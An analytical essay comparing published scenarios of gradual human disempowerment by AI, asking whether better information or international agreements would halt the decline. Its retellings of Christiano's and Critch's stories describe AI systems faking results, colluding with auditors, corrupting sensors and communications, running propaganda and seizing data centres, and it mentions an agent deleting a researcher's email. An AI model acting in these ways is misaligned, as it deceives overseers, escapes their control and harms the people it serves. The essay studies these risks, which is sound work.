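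"Gradual Disempowerment" also warns in its conclusion of harms that people "cannot easily conceptualize or even recognize in advance". The words "in advance" leave open that people might recognise such a harm once it arrived. They would then be too late only if the change had already become irreversible, which the paper presents as a risk but does not show.

All these passages are cautious, and most of them describe a decline in which people remain comfortable. People would notice if they could no longer afford food. Duvenaud told Wiblin that there might be a long period of luxury while the machine economy grows, followed by a frightening one once people have to compete with it for something scarce, such as land or energy. In the example above, if everyone spends the same fraction of their income on land, the human share of the land also falls from 80% to 16%, even though people have twice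 as much money. The decline would become easy to see at about the time people could no longer outbid the machines.

### Who loses by holding back

Competition appears throughout the paper. A company that insists on strict human oversight will make slower and eventually worse decisions than its rivals, perhaps until it can't compete. States that rely on people for defence or economic planning fall behind states that give more power to AI. If some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the world's strongest economies may be the ones whose citizens have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues quote the conclusion that "what is effective becomes mandatory" under competition, from a study by MacInnes and colleagues of how rivalry shapes states.

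Individuals face a milder form of the same pressure. Once AI mediates much of a society's conversation and entertainment, someone who refuses to use it misses out on friendships and shared experiences. "Gradual Disempowerment" compares this with having to hire a lawyer to deal with the legal system.

All of these pressures can operate even when people understand what is happening, and in one case publishing more accurate forecasts would speed up the decline. "Gradual Disempowerment" calls this case "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop developing skills that they expect AI to replace. Someone who correctly predicts that AI will soon translate better than people has less reason to spend five years becoming a translator, and an employer has less reason to train one. The supply of good human translators then shrinks before AI is ready to replace them, which makes switching to AI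 more urgent.

However, some of the incentives the paper describes have little to do with rivalry. AI officials would not take bribes, build a following or refuse orders on principle, so a ruler who feared no foreign power might still want them. AI could also make administration cheaper. A treaty between governments would not remove these motives, because the people signing it would benefit from using AI while their citizens lost power. Citizens would need a way to constrain their own government, which is a different problem from the dilemma between two equal firms.

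### When people come to like the change

People may also accept AI because they enjoy it. "Gradual Disempowerment" points out that AI can supply unlimited affection, patience and understanding, which few of us can get from other people. It notes that some people describe AI models as close friends and that some are trying to reduce the stigma around romantic relationships with AI. It lists these efforts, along with corporate lobbying and the race between states, as incentives already at work.

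As these relationships spread, people's idea of a good life may change. According to a footnote in the paper, culture shapes human preferences as well as reflecting them. The modern Western belief in individual freedom, for example, would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. Later generations might find it equally strange that their ancestors wanted to run governments themselves.

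This creates a difficulty for the paper's definition of alignment. If a society is aligned to the extent that it satisfies what people want, it can become more aligned by teaching people to want what it already provides. The difficulty is plainer in the conference version (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025, in *Position*), whose abstract replaces "human interests" with "human preferences". A change that someone approves of can still damage their interests, but it is harder to say that it goes against their preferences. "Gradual Disempowerment" replies in the footnote that one can still study how cultural patterns affect people's welfare. Its definition of disempowerment also avoids the problem, because it depends on whether people can command resources and influence outcomes, whatever they think about it.

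A scenario in which people's wants change fits neither an unnoticed decline nor visible competition. In the first section's example of a plain mistake, a firm got 3 by keeping people in charge and 2 by handing over to AI, but wrongly expected handing over to bring 4. Suppose its owners hand over, live with AI for ten years, and come to value the result at 4. They haven't miscalculated, so there is no mistake for a report to correct. No rival is forcing them either, and they would refuse to sign a ban on handing over that left them with 3. They have lost something by the values they held at the start, but gained by the values they hold now.

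It is often hard to tell whether AI has changed what people want or deceived them. The paper describes AI-made content so stimulating that it could override people's judgment and values. Some people might reject their new preferences if they learned how AI had produced them, which would mean they had missed the decline, while others would not mind. Similarly, when people learn that a company designed an app to hold their attention, some delete it and others keep scrolling.

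People's approval of an outcome also doesn't show that it is good. Kulveit and colleagues compare a possible future for human culture with the present situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose communities have little influence over the states they live in. They say a similar future for everybody would not be "obviously bad in and of itself", though people would be much less able to correct it if it turned harmful.

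Duvenaud objected when a commenter on LessWrong suggested that sharing the future with AIs might seem less undesirable if people came to regard them as persons. He asked whether this meant surrendering in advance to whoever takes over, and if so, "can I have all your stuff?" He wrote that people can make themselves happy by changing their values to suit the winner, but that by the same logic they could learn to be happy with anything. The commenter expected the view to become more popular, and Duvenaud agreed, but he thought most of those holding it would not be human.

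He gave Wiblin an example of where such a change in values could lead. A family has opted out of the economy and lives happily on an acre of land. Others begin to see this as "criminally decadent" because the same land and energy could support perhaps millions of virtual beings whom they consider more deserving.

People who foresaw this change in themselves might try to prevent it, as someone might hand over their car keys before drinking. For example, a country could make it very hard to repeal a law that reserves certain decisions for humans. That would require people to understand the risk while they still objected to it, and the law would bind descendants who might sincerely want it gone.

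### What the authors said afterwards

The clearest statement that people might see the danger and still keep competing came after publication, in Duvenaud's reply to Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt had objected that people with well-aligned AI could use it to protect their own power. Duvenaud accepted that this might work and said the main question was how hard it would be to escape a multipolar trap, a situation in which competition drives many parties towards an outcome none of them wants. He wrote that "we might be fine" if coordination is easy, but that if it's hard, "we might walk into a trap with eyes wide open".

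He was unsure which to expect, because he didn't know whether collective action gets easier or harder when everybody becomes smarter at once. He imagined several small states in an arms race, each with a highly intelligent AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or the more sophisticated ones might compete to be the first to make a commitment they can't withdraw. The weaker ones might then reject any complicated power-sharing deal because they fear they would eventually lose their power anyway.

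In another of his examples, monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a city. Some have human representatives who sincerely act for them, but other people and organisations care mainly about their own growth. The representatives "can see this is happening", but because they can't always create wealth as freely as everyone else, they become a small and weak constituency. Buyers offer enormous sums for the forest, and even monkeys with investments eventually have to sell their land and then go broke paying rent.

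This is a better example of visible competition than Duvenaud's English aristocrats, because the monkeys' representatives clearly understand both what is happening and the threat it poses. Duvenaud called it the closest simple analogy he had found and invited people to explain where it fails. One difference is that the monkeys never controlled the city, whereas people start out in control of the companies and governments that might displace them.

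Raymond Douglas, who led the paper with Kulveit, made a similar argument in reply to the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger. Roger thought the scenario was unlikely as long as developers could prevent AI from telling serious lies, no powerful society gave AI strong property rights before it could trust AI's values, and there was no all-out global war. He expected that owners would then know what their AI was doing and could change it, and that politicians could replace a system with obviously terrible results even if they did not understand how it worked.

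Douglas agreed that developers could probably prevent serious lying, but he didn't think the scenario depended on it, because ruthless optimisation can do a great deal of harm without any false statements. He also doubted that owners were so well informed even now, since he had little idea what the companies in his own share portfolio were doing. His main point, though, was that knowing might not help. A chief executive may notice that the company is doing something harmful to stay competitive. If its rivals are doing the same, stopping the harm is "a lot harder than shutting down a department". He made the same point about politicians, who are caught in bad incentives within parties, between parties and between states, so even an "obviously bad" result might not be enough to make them act. (He added that his co-authors might not agree with everything he said.)

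Roger was not persuaded. He pointed out that today's companies are also too complicated for their shareholders to follow, yet still make them money. He wanted to know how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why a politician couldn't win an election by promising to feed the hungry instead of building golden statues to AI. He asked for a simple story, even a caricature, in which every step was plausible and power ended up with AI instead of a few rich or corrupt people.

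Competition between companies does not by itself explain why every owner would lose, which is a serious challenge to the competition reading. A chief executive who can't stop an industry may still become very rich. "Gradual Disempowerment" answers that the state might stop protecting property once it no longer needs its citizens, though Duvenaud has called this part "fuzzier" than the rest. If that part is wrong, AI might leave most people powerless while a minority keeps control. The majority would still be disempowered, but the minority would have no reason to want it stopped.

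Kulveit wrote more about failures of understanding in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, which describes how thoughtful people respond to the argument. They say the state will redistribute wealth if workers lose their economic power, and democratic culture will keep the state responsive to its citizens. When asked about culture, they suggest that the economy or the government will provide a solution. He calls this a shell game because each reply moves the solution to a different part of society. Each reply is reasonable on its own, but together they assume that some part of society will stay healthy while AI weakens every part.

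He thinks specialists are especially prone to this, since an economist may know a lot about markets and assume that politics will keep working. If he is right, experts could each notice the trouble in their own field and still miss the overall decline. He also describes a "flinch", in which people follow the argument for a while and then drift to a more familiar AI risk. He suspects that careers and funding make some of these thoughts harder to have, and says that researchers at leading AI companies work for institutions with no interest in pursuing the argument too far. Competition would then be one reason people fail to notice the decline.

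Several readers explained it more simply. One had stopped after the executive summary because the scenario seemed unlikely. Another thought most people see too many grand theories about AI to examine each one, and predicted that a prestigious person's endorsement would help more than making the arguments 50% better. Kulveit replied that the introduction takes ten minutes to read, but the reader, who knew the authors and the field, had spent 20 or 30 minutes on the paper and not found it easy.

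These reactions are weak evidence about whether people would miss the decline. Kulveit's readers were judging a forecast, and someone who doubts a forecast of unemployment can still notice losing their job. The reactions are better evidence about whether people would identify the cause. If AI safety researchers find the mechanism hard to follow when its authors explain it to them, voters might well blame their lost influence on something else.

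### Would the truth, or an agreement, stop it?

The paper's scenario mostly fails the information test. If everybody learned tomorrow exactly how their influence depends on their usefulness, a company would still lose customers by keeping slow human managers, and a government would still fear a rival with a more automated army. Some people would abandon careers that AI was about to take over, which would speed up the decline. Information would help prevent simple mistakes, such as a ministry adopting an AI system without realising it can't easily go back, or voters accepting a redistribution scheme without asking what leverage they will have left. But it wouldn't remove the pressures the paper discusses most.

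The agreement test gives a more hopeful but less certain result. Kulveit and colleagues say that limits on AI's influence will work only with international coordination. They also expect most such limits to be temporary, because the incentive to evade them grows as the forbidden uses become more valuable. An enforceable agreement would, by definition, prevent that evasion. But states would have to enforce it, and according to the burden-shifting argument, states will care less about their citizens' influence as they need their citizens less. An agreement that depended on inspectors and courts would therefore have to protect them from automation too.

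People would also have to know what to put in the agreement. The paper lists as an open question how to distinguish AI that strengthens people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. A treaty written without an answer might ban useful medical software and permit AI that lets a government stop depending on its taxpayers.

On balance, the paper describes people who can see the competition but don't fully understand what they are losing, which makes the problem worse. They would probably need both better information and a way to hold one another to restraint, and even these would fail if most people had come to prefer the change. The strongest evidence for this reading is the "Not necessarily" passage, along with later comments by Duvenaud and Douglas. The paper never states it definitively, and a reader who gave more weight to its warnings about masked power and unrecognisable harms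 could reasonably emphasise people's failure to notice the decline, as Kulveit's later post does.

The timing makes both remedies harder to use. Duvenaud told Wiblin that society needs better ways to understand events, forecast and coordinate before it becomes too obvious that people have nothing left to contribute. Until then, governments and companies still have reasons to listen to people, but people have little reason to complain while the decline is comfortable.

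## Which way do other slow-decline scenarios lean?

Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), published two years after his "What failure looks like", describes people who understand their situation much better than those in the earlier piece. Society handles AI more competently than he expected, but aligning AI also proves harder and the ending is worse. He placed the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count, so it is more a check on whether a society that pays attention could still lose than a forecast.

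### People who see the danger and cannot stop alone

In one scenario, AI first runs factories, warehouses and construction sites, and later designs the factories and decides where investors put their money. American defence officials are frightened because they no longer know what a war would look like. Even so, their top priority is to keep the American boom going as fast as China's, because falling a few years behind could make the United States irrelevant.

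Soon nobody can judge a factory design or an investment plan by its reasoning, so people judge by results, which are sometimes faked. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt its outgoing communications to make everything look fine. People fix each of these problems by penalising AI for fraud that comes to light later, auditing the auditors, and installing so many cameras that a hundred others would catch anyone tampering with one.

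By then, the automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, chief executives get their talking points from AI, and the generals don't understand their own army. Christiano compares this to riding a train that is going too fast to jump off and is still speeding up. Many people are scared. Countries could still shut the new factories while experts work out what is happening, but any country that did so alone would be resigning itself to "military irrelevance". AI systems supply good forecasts of what would happen to a country that stopped without getting China to stop too. This accurate information adds to the pressure to continue, because governments can see what they would lose by stopping alone.

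This is the clearest example of visible competition so far, but competition isn't the only thing that keeps people from stopping. They are also getting beautiful new homes and excellent products, and they can't say exactly what the harm is while everything stays on track. A president who proposed a joint halt would be asking voters to give up a boom to avoid a disaster that nobody could describe.

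Countries in the story do cooperate on some things. When drones threaten to make anonymous theft and kidnapping easy, governments write rules that let investigators trace an attack to its owner, and they sign treaties against some of the worst abuses. They can tell these measures work because nobody is dying. But they strongly prefer rules that leave them just as competitive as before, and the drone rules require them to give up very little. They would have to give up far more for a halt, so their success with drones is weak evidence about whether they could agree to one.

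### How competition takes away understanding

For a while, watchdog systems can explain why an apparently minor event is a sign of trouble, and people act on the warnings. As the machinery grows more complicated, people can no longer tell real warnings from false ones. One kind of AI auditor finds no problem, while another, trained to be more sceptical, always finds one but can never demonstrate it in a way people would understand. Investigators who take a factory apart find huge numbers of components and can't tell what they are for. Eventually people become numb to the alarms.

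*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes the more familiar order of events, in which people first miss the decline and then lose the ability to stop it. Officials attend to other issues while AI makes decisions without them, and each decision they miss leaves them with less of the expertise and standing they would need to contest the next one. The paper rejects the usual view that this is just misallocated attention, since officials who later noticed the problem might no longer be able to act. In Christiano's story, people pay attention to the right problem from the start, but competition keeps them from slowing down, and the speed then destroys their understanding.

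Losing the warnings also makes an agreement harder to reach. Suppose two rival countries have the same payoffs as the two firms in the prisoner's dilemma: 3 each if both stop, 2 each if both continue, and 4 for a country that continues alone while the other gets 1. Now suppose that if either or both continue, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that leaves everyone with 0. If its rival stops, a country gets 3 by stopping and an average of 4(1 − p) by continuing, so it prefers to stop if p is above one quarter. If its rival continues, it gets an average of 1 − p by stopping and 2(1 − p) by continuing, so it prefers to continue.

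At a risk of 10%, the countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma and need penalties to hold them to an agreement. At 50% they are in a stag hunt, where each will stop if it trusts the other to stop. A warning that convinced both governments the risk was 50% could make a treaty much easier to keep, but Christiano's characters can no longer tell a 50% risk from a 10% one.

They also can no longer check compliance with a treaty. Late in the story, they can learn whether a factory makes household goods or weapons only by asking another AI system, which mainly learned in training to make sure nothing ever causes trouble. The story therefore passes the agreement test only while human inspectors can still understand what they are inspecting.

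Christiano's story ends with machines seizing the data centres, disabling or corrupting the sensors, and stopping or killing anyone who tries to intervene, all without leaving a trace in any report. Experts in the story aren't surprised. Christiano writes that people could not have avoided a sudden event "if only we'd known", because their only way to build better sensors was to slowly think of new ideas. In his central version, the world takes about three years to go from slightly weird to unrecognisable, but he guessed that it could really take anywhere from 3 to 30. He thought a much slower version would be significantly less scary, since people would have time to solve the problems.

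### Certainty that comes too late

Christiano had written his story a few months before he posted it, and a similar one by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, reminded him to post it. In Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), competing companies adopt software that can do their managers' jobs, and companies that hold back fall behind. Automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities increasingly trade with one another. Eventually they form a "production web" that can run without outside input, though it still sells people plenty of cheap goods.

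Critch tells the story several times, with AI replacing managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In a third, banks automate to keep up with companies that would otherwise stop using them. The ending is always the same, because the pressure to produce faster doesn't depend on who gives in to it first. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to skip the restaurant than to persuade one person. If companies behave similarly, a rule for the whole industry might be easier to achieve than restraint by a single firm.

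In the version with automated banks, many people worry in time. Governments demand regular reports on the companies' spending and on how their plans will benefit society. Then some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to relax their own rules or lose significance. When citizens later ask for a shutdown, governments find that this would mean fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them to survive.

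At this stage people are worried but not yet certain. Even the companies' board members can't tell whether the firms are serving people or just appeasing them. Lawyers can't make a case against the companies because competition law is concerned with harm to consumers, and consumers are getting very good deals. By the time people realise "with collective certainty" that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, the companies' facilities are everywhere, well defended, and necessary for meeting basic needs. The companies then use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

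Critch doesn't explain what finally convinces everyone, but the order of events suggests that the companies behave well enough to leave room for doubt while they still need people's approval. Conclusive evidence is likely to appear only when they no longer need to please people. By then people can no longer stop them, so a government that waited for proof would act too late.

Competition alone can't explain this ending. If the automated companies served their shareholders' interests, they could trade just as fast and still spend the profits on what shareholders want, which presumably includes having enough oxygen to breathe. In the story, the companies become harmful because developers tuned the AI to produce successful business practices, which left it with objectives that nobody can read. The production web therefore combines visible competitive pressure with a hidden flaw in the AI's objectives.

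Critch's fastest version leans much further towards people missing the decline. Autonomous software organisations make deals with almost every major company within 150 days and run anonymous news sites that present the new economy favourably. Most people don't notice how much influence the organisations have, though well-connected executives and some government agencies do. By the end of the first year, the organisations are building 100,000 free houses a day and giving homeowners cars and yachts so that they won't support regulation. Some officials are alarmed, but governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic because everything looks so beneficial.

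### When nobody is in charge of the harm

Critch retold the production web two years later with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *TASRA* (2023), which classifies large-scale risks from AI by who is accountable for them. *TASRA* puts the production web under "diffusion of responsibility", which covers harm from technology that no single group is mainly responsible for creating. Its real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many different companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. People were able to reverse the damage afterwards.

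The new version adds a turning point that is "difficult for the characters in it to perceive". The web changes from helpful to harmful so slowly that people struggle to organise against it, and eventually they can't reverse the change. This sounds like an unnoticed decline, but Critch and Russell's analysis of the story also says that competitive pressure drove companies to hand over control, and that people could not agree on when to slow down or by how much.

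The two explanations are compatible. Suppose one government thinks the turning point has passed and another thinks it is ten years away. Both might want a treaty that stops the web in time, but they will disagree about whether to enforce it this year, because the second government would give up ten years of growth for what it considers no benefit. Better measurements could narrow the disagreement, but the governments would still have to trust each other to stop.

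Critch and Russell want help both with noticing harm and with stopping it. They compare AI to food containing traces of lead, which can slowly damage people's mental health even though nobody could detect the lead in a single meal. Regulators solve this by testing food, and they can keep unsafe products off the shelves. For AI, Critch and Russell propose institutions that monitor how algorithms interact worldwide, because an individual company may be unable to notice the harm it contributes to. They also want enforceable rules in many places at once. Otherwise, they warn, laws such as Europe's data protection regulation may only determine where harmful algorithms run.

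Another of their stories raises a difficulty for the agreement test. Neighbouring governments use an AI to help negotiate laws and treaties, and the company behind the AI trains it to maximise how much they use it. It settles minor disputes in ways that please the officials involved, while making the agreements between their governments increasingly complicated. The governments come to depend on it, trade declines, wars become more frequent, and no country can negotiate its way out. These countries already have plenty of agreements, but they need ones they understand well enough to tell whether they are working.

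### Does the frog have to be unaware?

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh compares a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligent AI causes a sudden disaster, with an accumulative one. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. She calls this a "boiling frog scenario", after the tale of a frog that stays in a pot because the water heats up too slowly for it to notice.

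People in her main example notice a lot. By 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. People censor themselves because they know AI is watching them. Governments consider a universal basic income, but political constraints and corporate opposition to the necessary taxes keep it from doing much. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and years of fabricated news make it harder to restore order. Countries are too busy with their own crises to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

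Kasirzadeh takes her mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A small disturbance spreads through the connections, feedback amplifies it, and the whole system changes abruptly once it crosses a threshold. This can happen even when people are paying attention. A blackout can bring down a bank even if economists have worried about the risk for years. But people may miss how the separate harms combine. Kasirzadeh argues that separate groups of experts study social, catastrophic and existential risks, leaving gaps where dangers "can accumulate unnoticed".

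A made-up example shows how two diligent regulators could miss such a danger. Suppose the power grid and the banking system each have a serious failure in 10% of years. If the failures are unrelated, both happen in 1% of years. If banks then switch to AI systems that depend on the grid, so that a grid failure brings a 60% chance of a banking failure, both happen in 6% of years. The overall rate of banking failures could still stay at 10% if the new systems made them rarer when the grid was working. Each regulator would then report no change, even though the chance of a double failure had risen sixfold.

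Kasirzadeh therefore proposes a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. She reserves centralised control, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation, mainly for the risk of a sudden takeover. Monitoring could reveal the connection between the grid and the banks. It would do less about the other problems in her 2040 example, where corporations resist taxes that everyone knows about, and small countries join one of two rival technology blocs because they can't risk being isolated.

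*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual accounts, points out that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. But the scenario's blackouts, market crashes and riots could halt the investment and chip production that this progress requires. People would then get a pause without having agreed to one, though they might not be able to use it well.

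### Rulers who have no reason to object

In most of these stories, the decision-makers eventually suffer from their own decisions, but *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes a decline in which they might do very well. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine expect governments and companies to lose their reasons to invest in ordinary people once AI does the work, and they make the same comparison with rentier states. They call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that leaves many such states poor and badly governed.

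In Drago and Laine's scenario, the decline begins quietly. In 2030, an AI system does a junior employee's job better and faster for $10,000 a year, which is at least 80% cheaper. Most companies respond by hiring fewer graduates, which nobody experiences as being fired. Later, companies use a recession or a bad quarter as an occasion for layoffs, and AI replaces increasingly senior employees. The public grows resentful, but chief executives who keep their human staff lose to competitors who don't. Some boards eventually replace the chief executive with AI too.

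Governments could track this shift in their own accounts. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. According to Drago and Laine, the curse is taking hold when other governments start to rely on taxes from AI companies the way these two rely on oil. A finance minister would almost certainly notice such a change, but might well welcome the revenue.

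Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how much then depends on the ruler's other incentives. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s and later earned just over $8,000 per person per year from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the wealth, it fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite research by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. So Omanis benefited because their ruler feared revolt, and Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to remove that fear.

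Better information would mostly not help in this scenario. Rulers already know what is happening and may not mind, while workers know but have little left to bargain with. Information could still help if it came early. Drago and Laine cite a study that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Voters who understood the curse before it took hold might be able to protect their institutions while politicians still needed their support.

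The agreement test gives a mixed result. A country that taxes AI companies to fund a basic income may fall behind countries that don't, and a treaty setting a minimum tax would remove that obstacle. But the treaty would give a ruler no reason to spend the money on citizens. Drago and Laine also doubt that AI will provide better ways to coordinate before it replaces workers. They oppose a global authority with the power to halt AI, because people would have little protection if it abused that power.

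They would rather develop technology that makes people more useful, which would change the payoffs. In the two-firm dilemma, suppose better tools add 2 to the value of keeping people in charge, whatever the rival does. If the rival keeps people, a firm now gets 5 by doing the same and 4 by handing over. If the rival hands over, the firm gets 3 by keeping people and 2 by handing over too. Both firms therefore keep people, without a treaty or any new knowledge. But AI working alone will keep improving, so the tools would have to improve at least as fast.

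### A danger in plain sight

All of these scenarios rely on a competitor, a hidden flaw or a selfish ruler to explain why people don't stop. Kendiukhov thinks plain incompetence might be enough. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026) complains that most stories of AI catastrophe feature fairly sensible people because the writers are trying to persuade readers who believe sensible people would prevent a disaster.

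A collection of scenarios is poor evidence of what people would notice, because each scenario's assumptions depend partly on what its writer wants to show. Christiano deliberately imagined a society more competent than the one he expected. Anyone who wants to show that catastrophe is possible even when people see it coming will write about visible competition, however likely people are to miss the danger in reality.

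Kendiukhov imagines AI only slightly more capable than humans, working with human sympathisers to develop a deadly virus. The project is slow and partly documented on public blogs, but the people who care about it have no power. Those in power are busy or have listened to somebody with an interest in denying the problem. In other examples, a minister orders a lab to switch off its safety filters because they hurt the country's competitiveness, officials play down early deaths, and companies skip a safety technique because it would raise their costs by 2%.

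The post supports this pessimism with real mistakes. OpenAI once accidentally reversed a model's training signal, which taught the model to write the most sexually explicit text it could. The staff were asleep and found out only after training finished. At Meta, a director of AI alignment had to run to her computer to stop an AI agent from deleting her email. These incidents show that experts can be careless, but they are much weaker evidence that governments would ignore deaths, because the people involved recognised the problem as soon as they saw it.

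Some of what Kendiukhov calls incompetence may also be competition. If a company has revenue of 100 and costs of 95, a safety technique that raises its costs by 2% cuts its profit from 5 to 3.1, a drop of 38%. Even a competent manager might hesitate over that. An agreement would help, because a law that imposed the same cost on every competitor would let them all raise prices slightly. It would help much less if the government responsible for enforcing the law was the one telling labs to drop their safety measures.

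Kendiukhov lists possible failures and invites others to turn them into full scenarios. Many would be sudden disasters rather than a gradual loss of influence. But in one, which the longer stories leave out, the facts are public, stopping would require little sacrifice, and people still don't stop. One commenter hoped that a near miss with severe damage would make organisations more careful. Another thought that clumsy AI was more likely to wreck chip factories and research labs than to kill everyone, which would leave survivors and stall AI development.

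The table below compares these scenarios with Christiano's 2019 essay and the 2025 paper. Where a result changes over time, it gives both.

| Scenario | Who notices | When | What prevents action | Information test | Agreement test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What failure looks like", Part I | The public vaguely; elites disagree | Early for small failures, late for the whole | False measures of success, then repairs too complex to follow | Passes early, uncertain later | Fails without better information |
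| "What failure looks like", Part II | Most people, but not how large the risk is | Before the collapse | Uncertainty, expense and no clear warning | Depends on the size of the risk | Passes if countries already think the risk is large |
| "Gradual Disempowerment" | Many see the competition, fewer what they are losing | While most people are still comfortable | Competition, and the growing influence of those who gain | Mostly fails | May pass if people know what to protect |
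| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Nearly everyone | Early, but understanding fades | Fear of military irrelevance, then incomprehensible machines | Mostly fails | Passes early, fails late |
| Production web, slow versions | Regulators and board members suspect; later everyone is certain | Certainty comes after lock-in | Competition, doubt about when to stop, then dependence | Fails without an agreement | Fails without better information |
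| Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk | Most people see the separate harms, few how they combine | Before the triggering attack | Divided oversight, corporate resistance and rival blocs | Partly passes | Partly passes |
| Drago and Laine's intelligence curse | Employers and governments, then workers | From the first hiring cuts | Rulers gain, and workers lose their leverage | Mostly fails, but early warnings may help | Removes rivalry between states, not rulers' motives |
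| *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* | Anyone who follows the public warnings | Early | Indifference, poor judgement and small costs | Fails | Passes only where cost is the obstacle |

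## Would honest AI advisers make people notice, and would that be enough?

The most serious objection to the idea that people would miss their own disempowerment is that AI capable of running an economy should also be able to predict where that economy is heading and tell anyone who asks.

The objection assumes that developers have solved alignment, so each user has an AI that understands the world well and tries to do what the user wants. Most people don't want to lose their power, so they will ask the AI what would happen if they handed it a company or a ministry. An aligned AI will tell them the truth, and if the plan would leave them powerless, they will choose a different one.

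In his exchange with Kulveit about "Gradual Disempowerment", Ryan Greenblatt argued that people would ask AI about different ways of organising a government or a company, and would "do something else" if it predicted total human disempowerment. He finds it very hard to believe that developers could align AI with individual users and nobody would ask it for advice. He accepts that some organisations might deceive the public and some people might use AI to seize power, but he doesn't believe that very powerful people would fail to ask before their own organisations had deluded them. Even a purely selfish board member has a reason to ask, because the answer affects their own power.

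Greenblatt added that problems people can solve only by coordinating "might not be like this". His argument therefore mainly counters scenarios in which people miss the decline, and is much weaker against those in which they see it but cannot stop competing.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson asks how the process would disempower Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the leading AI companies. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that these people would want truthful AI and could presumably get it, so they would be "informed about their upcoming disempowerment". He also makes a separate claim about competition, that coordinating to prevent this outcome "seems easy" with so few people involved.

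Davidson, who calls his notes very rough, thinks ordinary people could well lose their power to a small group of owners and officials, but he doubts that this group would lose its power too. He guesses that total disempowerment with alignment solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

### Asking, believing and acting

Advice can stop the decline only if people ask for it, believe it and act on it. Failures at each step add up, as the stag hunt in the first section shows. In that game, a firm that knows the true payoffs keeps its people only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

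Suppose 80% of firms ask an honest AI adviser and 80% of those believe the answer. Then 64% of firms know the truth. Each of these firms has a better than even chance of facing a rival that also knows, so they can all keep their people. If both figures are 70%, only 49% of firms know the truth, and even those firms hand their people's work over to AI.

The objection also holds only if the adviser knows the answer. One commenter on Greenblatt's exchange with Kulveit suggested that developers will build whatever sells, which might be AI that is very good at tasks with quick feedback but bad at predicting how a society will change. Davidson also allows that the outcome might be unclear even to superintelligent AI. An honest adviser would then say that it didn't know, and a leader who wanted to go ahead could take that as permission.

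### Unwise people with good advisers

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied to Greenblatt by arguing both sides. On the optimistic side, he agreed that people who hear a bad forecast will ask what they can do about it, and that AI might suggest new ways to coordinate. On the pessimistic side, he proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", according to which an AI that serves the preferences of unwise people will not supply the wisdom they lack.

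One of Byrnes's examples is Hugo Chávez, who imposed strict price controls on basic goods as president of Venezuela. Chávez could have consulted the best economists in the world, and Byrnes thinks they would all have warned him against it. Eight years later, Venezuela had the highest inflation in the world, according to an article in *The Economist* that Almeida (2011) reposted.

"All" may be too strong. The Japan Times' *Two views of Hugo Chavez* (2006) repeats a joke that five economists will give five answers to a question, or six if one went to Harvard. It also says that foreign investment in Venezuela grew from $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion in a year. But this disagreement was about the whole economy, and economists might have agreed more about price controls.

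The early good news may have made the advice harder to believe. Caracas Chronicles' *More from that Francisco Rodríguez piece* (2008) quotes Rodríguez's argument that initial successes convince populist leaders they were right to ignore most economists, and that they start to correct the policy only when the economy "has veered out of control". Warnings about gradual disempowerment could be hard to believe for the same reason, since people might enjoy years of growth after their advisers first warned them.

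The example doesn't show which step failed. Chávez may not have asked his economists, may not have believed their answer, or may have cared more about something else. If an AI adviser had already given a leader thousands of correct answers, the leader would have more reason to trust its next one than Chávez had to trust his economists. But a record of short-term successes is weaker evidence that a 30-year forecast is right.

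Byrnes's other example is the rules on COVID testing early in the pandemic. In February 2020, American laboratories needed emergency authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration before they could use tests they had developed themselves, even though the government's own test kits were faulty. Officials had enough expertise available to see the problem without a superintelligent adviser, and the main failure was in acting on it. But the agency relaxed the rule at the end of that month. This is some evidence for Greenblatt's side, because officials corrected a bad policy once the harm became urgent, though a slow loss of influence might never feel that urgent.

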